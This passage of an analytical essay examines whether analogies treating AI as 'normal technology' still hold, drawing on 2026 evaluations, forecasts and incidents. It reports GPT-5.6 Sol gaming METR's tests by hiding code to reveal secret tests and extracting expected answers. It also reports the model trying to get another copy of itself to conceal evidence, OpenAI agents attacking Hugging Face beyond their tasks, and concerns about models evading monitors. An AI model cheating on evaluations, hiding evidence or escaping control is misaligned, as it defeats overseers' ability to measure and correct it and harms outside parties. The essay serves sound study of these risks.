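A measure can also reach its ceiling. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, because its hardest questions are rarely much harder than its easiest. Once models can answer most of the questions, scores flatten, and a reader may conclude that AI has stopped improving.

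METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a ceiling on what it could measure, and the model also gamed the test. METR (2026) defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

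| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The model's estimate would be well below the software team's 40-hour limit under the first rule and well above it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

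METR's usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures. This keeps its figures comparable, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

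METR also warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It took some comfort in Sol's fairly open misbehavior, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. The signal in the second row of the signal table is ambiguous for the same reason, since a monitor that blocks almost nothing may be watching either well-behaved agents or agents that know how to get past it.

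### Conditions stated in advance

People can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Anthropic once predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes the company had also made predictions for the time before then. It considers the prediction unlikely to come true, but restates it precisely enough that it could be proved wrong and describes what would have to happen in the meantime for it to come true. These intermediate steps let critics find out who was right without waiting until 2027.

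Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, includes a threshold of two years' progress in one, where the doubling must be sustained and caused by AI. In effect, crossing this threshold would mean that a shared fact has lapsed, namely that people set the pace at which AI improves, as they did with dynamos.

It can be hard to tell whether the condition has been met. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size and wording, and because people generally have difficulty answering such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a lot before AI could do all of it.

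Later estimates rose quickly. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's November estimate was about 2 times, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

Cotra, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". But the condition counts only the acceleration that AI causes, and METR attributed about 80% of the total to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert that share into a speed-up of 1.7 times, which is close to the result of attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into roughly 1.2 to 2.4. On that reading, the best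 estimate is a little below the threshold, but the evidence doesn't rule out that Anthropic has passed it. It is also unclear how long the speed-up must last to count as "sustained", as the condition requires.

According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. The condition includes a number that Anthropic set in advance, which is much better than a promise to act when AI becomes dangerous. But the company also holds the data, decides whether the condition is met and bears the burden of a positive result, which is a weakness.

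The AI Futures Project has no such conflict, but it has had trouble choosing what to measure. Its forecasts centre on an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It first estimated the date of this milestone from METR's time horizons. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. He may have had good reasons, but the cut equals about 1.6 doublings. At the project's estimate of four to four and a half months per doubling, it made the forecast date six or seven months earlier without any model having improved.

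By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of this method "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other markers, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes those companies' engineers, and they prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If uplift were 1.5 today and the remainder doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 in six months, 3 in a year and 5 in eighteen months.

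The markers have given conflicting results. According to an exchange on Second Thoughts about the AI 2027 scenario, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date, while the leading companies' revenue had reached 80%. Revenue later exceeded the prediction. Anyone who had picked one marker in advance would have reached a clear verdict, but it would have depended on which marker they picked.

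In November, one result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given AI under a 4% chance of speeding up progress by 1.7 times by that month. They published the miss, moved their forecasts for AI that could replace a company's human researchers into 2027, and admitted that they did not yet know why the model was wrong. A stated condition should lead to this kind of revision, which was possible only because they had written down the 4% estimate.

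Lifland and colleagues extrapolate in several ways, with results from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but their new forecasts are less well supported than the number of methods suggests. Some of the methods rely on METR's estimate and Anthropic's chart of its automated work, which both come from inside one company. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a burst, several of the methods will be wrong together.

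### Facts that lapse inside laboratories first

An outsider who followed only released models in 2026 could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only with the internal models included. According to The Indian Express, METR examined three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Staff using the most capable one reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These reports are weak evidence of the size of the gain, but they came from people who had used models that nobody outside could test.

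The risk report that Anthropic published in August was also out of date almost as soon as it appeared. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A shared fact can lapse inside an AI laboratory and still hold elsewhere. An insurer's staff may go on approving every step an agent takes while Anthropic's researchers leave thousands of agents running. For the insurer, news from the laboratory is an early sign of what its own staff may soon be able to do with the next release. For anyone relying on a claim about AI companies, such as a legislator deciding whether people still direct their research, the same news is direct evidence, though it may arrive months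 late.

Outside evaluators can shorten that delay, though the company still controls some of what they can say. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thinks testing a model before release cannot establish whether it has learned to evade monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

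McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details would help competitors. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a much weaker one for withholding simple counts, such as how long agents run for each hour their operators work or how many changes no person has reviewed. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some figures of this sort, and a competitor would learn little from seeing them every month.

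## What to conclude once a shared fact has lapsed

Suppose AI companies did publish such counts, and the counts showed that customers had stopped reading most of the code their agents write. The comparison with earlier office software would no longer give those customers a reason to expect mistakes to do little harm. It would not follow that mistakes will now do great harm, or that every comparison between AI and software is worthless.

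### What loses support

When the shared fact behind an analogy lapses, the analogy no longer supports its conclusion, which is then only as likely as the remaining evidence makes it. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes while the revert rate stayed low. A manager who had expected many more bugs because of the decline in review would have been wrong, at least so far.

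Suppose AI's economic effects will be slow if organizations rebuild slowly. Concluding that the effects will be fast because organizations are rebuilding quickly would be a mistake, which logicians call denying the antecedent. Unreliable agents, or a lack of customers for the extra output, could still delay the effects, so a forecast of fast effects needs separate support.

A conclusion that rested on a lapsed fact is unsupported but not necessarily false, unless the conclusion includes that fact. For example, if someone says he could have stopped an agent because he was watching it, but he was asleep, his claim is false.

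A comparison often supports several conclusions, and when a shared fact lapses, only the conclusions that rest on it are affected. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about their own framework in their September 2025 guide. They argue on economic grounds that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption, and on safety that people can control AI systems. Since the two arguments barely overlap, they think a reader can accept one and reject the other.

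A conclusion may also survive because a different argument supports it. *ai is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway. It argues that because AI is not normal, it is especially important not to slow down work on defences. A government that had adopted those policies because of the comparison with electricity would have to re-examine them if the comparison failed, but it might keep them.

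### Groups the lapse does not reach

Even if scientists made a few people without mothers, as Norton imagines, we could still infer that anyone born before then had a mother. In the same way, a fact about AI can lapse for some systems or users and still hold for the rest.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a scale that helps describe how far a lapse has spread. Level 2 covers behaviour that has appeared in use but remains sporadic, Level 3 a consistent pattern across different deployments, Level 4 widespread incidents, and Level 5 cases where the means of control have failed and corrections do not work. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the 2026 incidents at Level 2. That seems right for how far the behaviour has spread, though the incidents also involved some measurable harm and strategic concealment,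 which the description of Level 4 mentions. It is therefore false that all agents stay within their tasks, but a bookkeeper whose agent can only read one spreadsheet can still rely on that agent to do so.

Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, makes a similar argument about cars. Engineers who tested cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes would wreck many crash test dummies, but that wouldn't show that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the more worrying AI incidents were tests of this kind. But a crash test harms only dummies, while OpenAI's test harmed a company that wasn't taking part. The comparison may still hold for the products people buy, but it fails for the tests.

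### Two ways to be wrong

People usually have to decide whether to rely on an analogy before they know whether its shared fact has lapsed. They can mistakenly keep an analogy that has expired or drop one that is still sound.

Let p be the probability that the fact has lapsed, E the cost of dropping the analogy too early, and K the cost of keeping it too late. Someone who drops the analogy is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)E. Someone who keeps it is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of pK. Dropping is the better choice when pK > (1 − p)E, which rearranges to

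p > E / (E + K).

A bank that relies on its reviewers to catch errors in AI-written code will hold back every release for a second check if it drops the analogy. If doing this needlessly would cost 1 unit, and releasing code after the reviewers had stopped catching errors would cost 4, the bank should drop the analogy when the probability that they have stopped exceeds 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

| Probability of lapse | Expected cost of dropping | Expected cost of keeping | Better choice |
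|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | Keep |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | Drop |

If the bank sees a 30% chance that an analogy no longer holds, it should drop the analogy, even though it thinks the analogy probably does. People insure their houses for the same reason, although most houses never burn down.

The bank can often do better by testing its reviewers before it decides. Suppose, as before, that they would fail an auditor's test 80% of the time after a lapse and 20% of the time otherwise, and that the bank drops the analogy only if they fail. If the chance of a lapse is 30%, the bank would keep an expired analogy 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time and drop a sound one 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time. The expected cost is 0.06 × 4 + 0.14 × 1 = 0.38, compared with 0.7 for dropping the analogy without a test, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.32.

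The harm from dropping an analogy by mistake depends on what people do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. Requiring firms to log what their agents do would do little harm whether or not the analogy still holds, so a much lower probability that it has lapsed is enough to justify the requirement. It makes sense to set a separate probability threshold for each measure instead of a single one for giving up the analogy.

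The rule's results are only as reliable as the numbers people put into it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of apocalyptic environmentalism, calls for examining the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists one from 2024 whose title describes AI existential risk probabilities as "too unreliable to inform policy".

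The probability that the shared fact has lapsed is less open to this objection, because someone can check whether it has. The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. Anyone who thinks keeping a lapsed analogy is a million times as harmful as dropping a sound one gets a threshold of about one in a million, so almost any doubt becomes a reason to drop the analogy. A bank can look up what past errors cost it, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. In that case, the rule mainly helps to explain why two people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what to do.

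### How Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on loss-of-control incidents in which they admit three mistakes. They had given too little attention to the risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

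Narayanan and Kapoor also became more cautious about control, which means limiting from outside what an AI system can do. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that achieving control without alignment (changing the system itself so that it is less likely to take harmful actions) "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they were still cautiously optimistic, but wrote that control is not a solved problem and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

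They kept most of the framework. They still think people should identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each, instead of assuming that any rogue agent leads to catastrophe. They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small.

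This evidence for continuity is weaker than it looks. The record includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so the agents in it will tend to look bad at hiding even if others are good at it. Discovery was also fairly slow. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic found its incidents only when it went back to look, after OpenAI's had become public.

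### Control or alignment

Many people who have looked at the same incidents think the models themselves are the main problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the attack as mainly a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Mowshowitz agrees that supervision also failed, but thinks the alignment failure matters most. In his view, a model fails when it tries to hack what it should know is a real target, whether or not it succeeds.

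Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, goes further in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He compares the attack to an attempted AI takeover and finds that it followed almost the same course. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

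Both sides accept that the agents went far beyond their tasks, but they disagree about what had kept earlier systems within theirs. If it was mainly the companies' precautions, as Narayanan and Kapoor's reading implies, companies can make the shared fact true again by taking better precautions, and the analogy will then be justified again. If it was mainly that earlier systems weren't capable enough to get out, as Christiano's argument suggests, better barriers will hold only until models learn to get around them.

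After companies tighten their controls, researchers could count AI agents' escape attempts as well as their escapes. If escapes stop but attempts keep rising, only the barriers are keeping the agents in. A fall in attempts would be harder to interpret, as METR warned when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

A legislator could support some policies, such as shared standards, without first deciding whether Christiano or Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the models. Narayanan and Kapoor see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier". Christiano wants transparency and shared safety standards, though he also thinks companies should probably slow down now.

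### Could anything refute "normal technology"?

Some readers suspect that Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" so broadly that nothing could count against calling AI normal. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to electricity and the internet, and also to AI far more advanced than today's. If AI is still normal when agents can break into another company, readers can fairly ask what would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds.

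In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it "a very weak claim". They say they are only proposing that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They think this is worth saying because people who expect superintelligence reject it, and each worldview can seem obvious to those who hold it. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their phrase "unless and until" makes the same exception.

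That explains why the thesis sounds empty to people who already believe it, but it doesn't show that anything could refute it. The guide does make some claims definite enough to be proved false. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction leaves room for argument. If AI raised more money for a charity than human fundraisers could, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't against the donor's interests. But if AI repeatedly and clearly beat the best human teams in forecasting tournaments, they would have trouble defending the forecasting prediction.

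A more central claim has already failed. According to the guide's summary of the thesis, AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. But OpenAI said the main cause of the Hugging Face attack was a research model used only internally, so the harm reached an outside company before any release. Narayanan and Kapoor then admitted that they had neglected such risks. This shows that people can refute parts of the framework and that Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes accept the result.

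The suspicion is more justified for the label. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. Even if the description turns out false, someone can still recommend that people treat AI as a tool and keep control of it. That makes the label very hard to refute as a whole, and anyone who uses it as a premise should say which of the three they mean. In the September 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do propose one new test of their framework's usefulness, which is whether public anger leads companies to change how they behave. They could make the test much more precise by naming the precautions they expect and a date.

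### Finding another source

When one analogy fails, people tend to look for another, which must also rest on a shared fact.

Delegation to an employee is an obvious replacement for the crane comparison. An employer tells a worker what to achieve, leaves the worker to decide how, and is often absent when something goes wrong. In many legal systems the employer must still pay for harm the worker does in the course of the job. Unlike the crane comparison, this one can support holding a firm responsible for an agent that nobody was watching, because the shared fact is delegation, which doesn't require anyone to watch. It is less clear who the employer is when one company builds the agent and another uses it, a problem that also arises with temp agency workers. Employees behave well partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, so the comparison gives no reason to expect an agent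 to be as careful.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a bigger change. They think policymakers are caught in an "analogy trap", classifying AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and ending up with conflicting rules. They would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and design checks and balances among the four. They base this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, and do not claim that AI is conscious or a person.

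This is also an analogy, comparing AI to states and enterprises. The shared fact would be that some AI systems hold power of their own, but the loan example doesn't establish that. A bank that uses AI to approve loans chose the system, sets its limits and can replace it, so the power still seems to belong to the bank. A system that its owner could not realistically overrule or switch off would be better evidence. Until someone finds one, calling AI an actor may help companies blame their systems, which Molnar has already observed companies doing.

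The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the OpenAI agents to human societies, describing them as a series of "AI civilizations" in a widely read account of the attack. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objects to the account and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who grants that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but calls the account misleading. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* warns that such language leads people to assume agents have human motives and then misjudge why they act as they do.

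Whether the objection holds depends on what someone infers from the comparison. To infer that many agents working together can do things that one could not, the only shared fact they need is coordination, and the agents did coordinate. Inferring that the agents will fight to preserve their group also requires a lasting attachment to it, and there is little evidence of that.

### Uses that don't need a shared fact

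*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often dismiss the comparison because AI is software with many uses, while nuclear weapons are physical objects with one. Hatz replies that the two don't need to be closely similar for researchers to use the comparison as a source of concepts, as a warning about what won't work, and as a way to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss.

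Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the concept of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" from mutual assured destruction. It describes a situation in which rival states are deterred from seeking dominance through AI because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The term can help people think even if no such situation exists. But a prediction that the threat would deter anyone depends on a shared fact, such as each side's ability to find and reach the other's data centres.

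Warnings are more mixed than Hatz's argument suggests. Many of the works she reviewed doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work, partly because inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. That lesson comes from a difference between the two technologies, so it needs no shared fact. The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and they infer that rivals would also see an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead as unfair. This is a forecast by analogy, so it does need a warrant, but the warrant is probably durable because it depends on how states treat their rivals and hardly at all on what AI can do.

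The third use is the least likely to expire. In the years after 1945, governments seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. No advance in AI can change that, so the example will remain a good reply to anyone who says governments would never consider such a monopoly, though it isn't evidence that they would agree to one.

Bartha values analogies because they suggest what to investigate, and expired analogies can still do that. Someone who no longer compares agents with cranes can still ask what a crane inspector would ask, such as who trained the operator, where the emergency stop is and who might be standing under the load, but has to study the agent to find the answers.

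Hatz notes that early studies often compared AI with nuclear physics around the time of the first bomb, while more recent ones often draw on the treaties and inspections that came later. She suggests that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can complete their studies.
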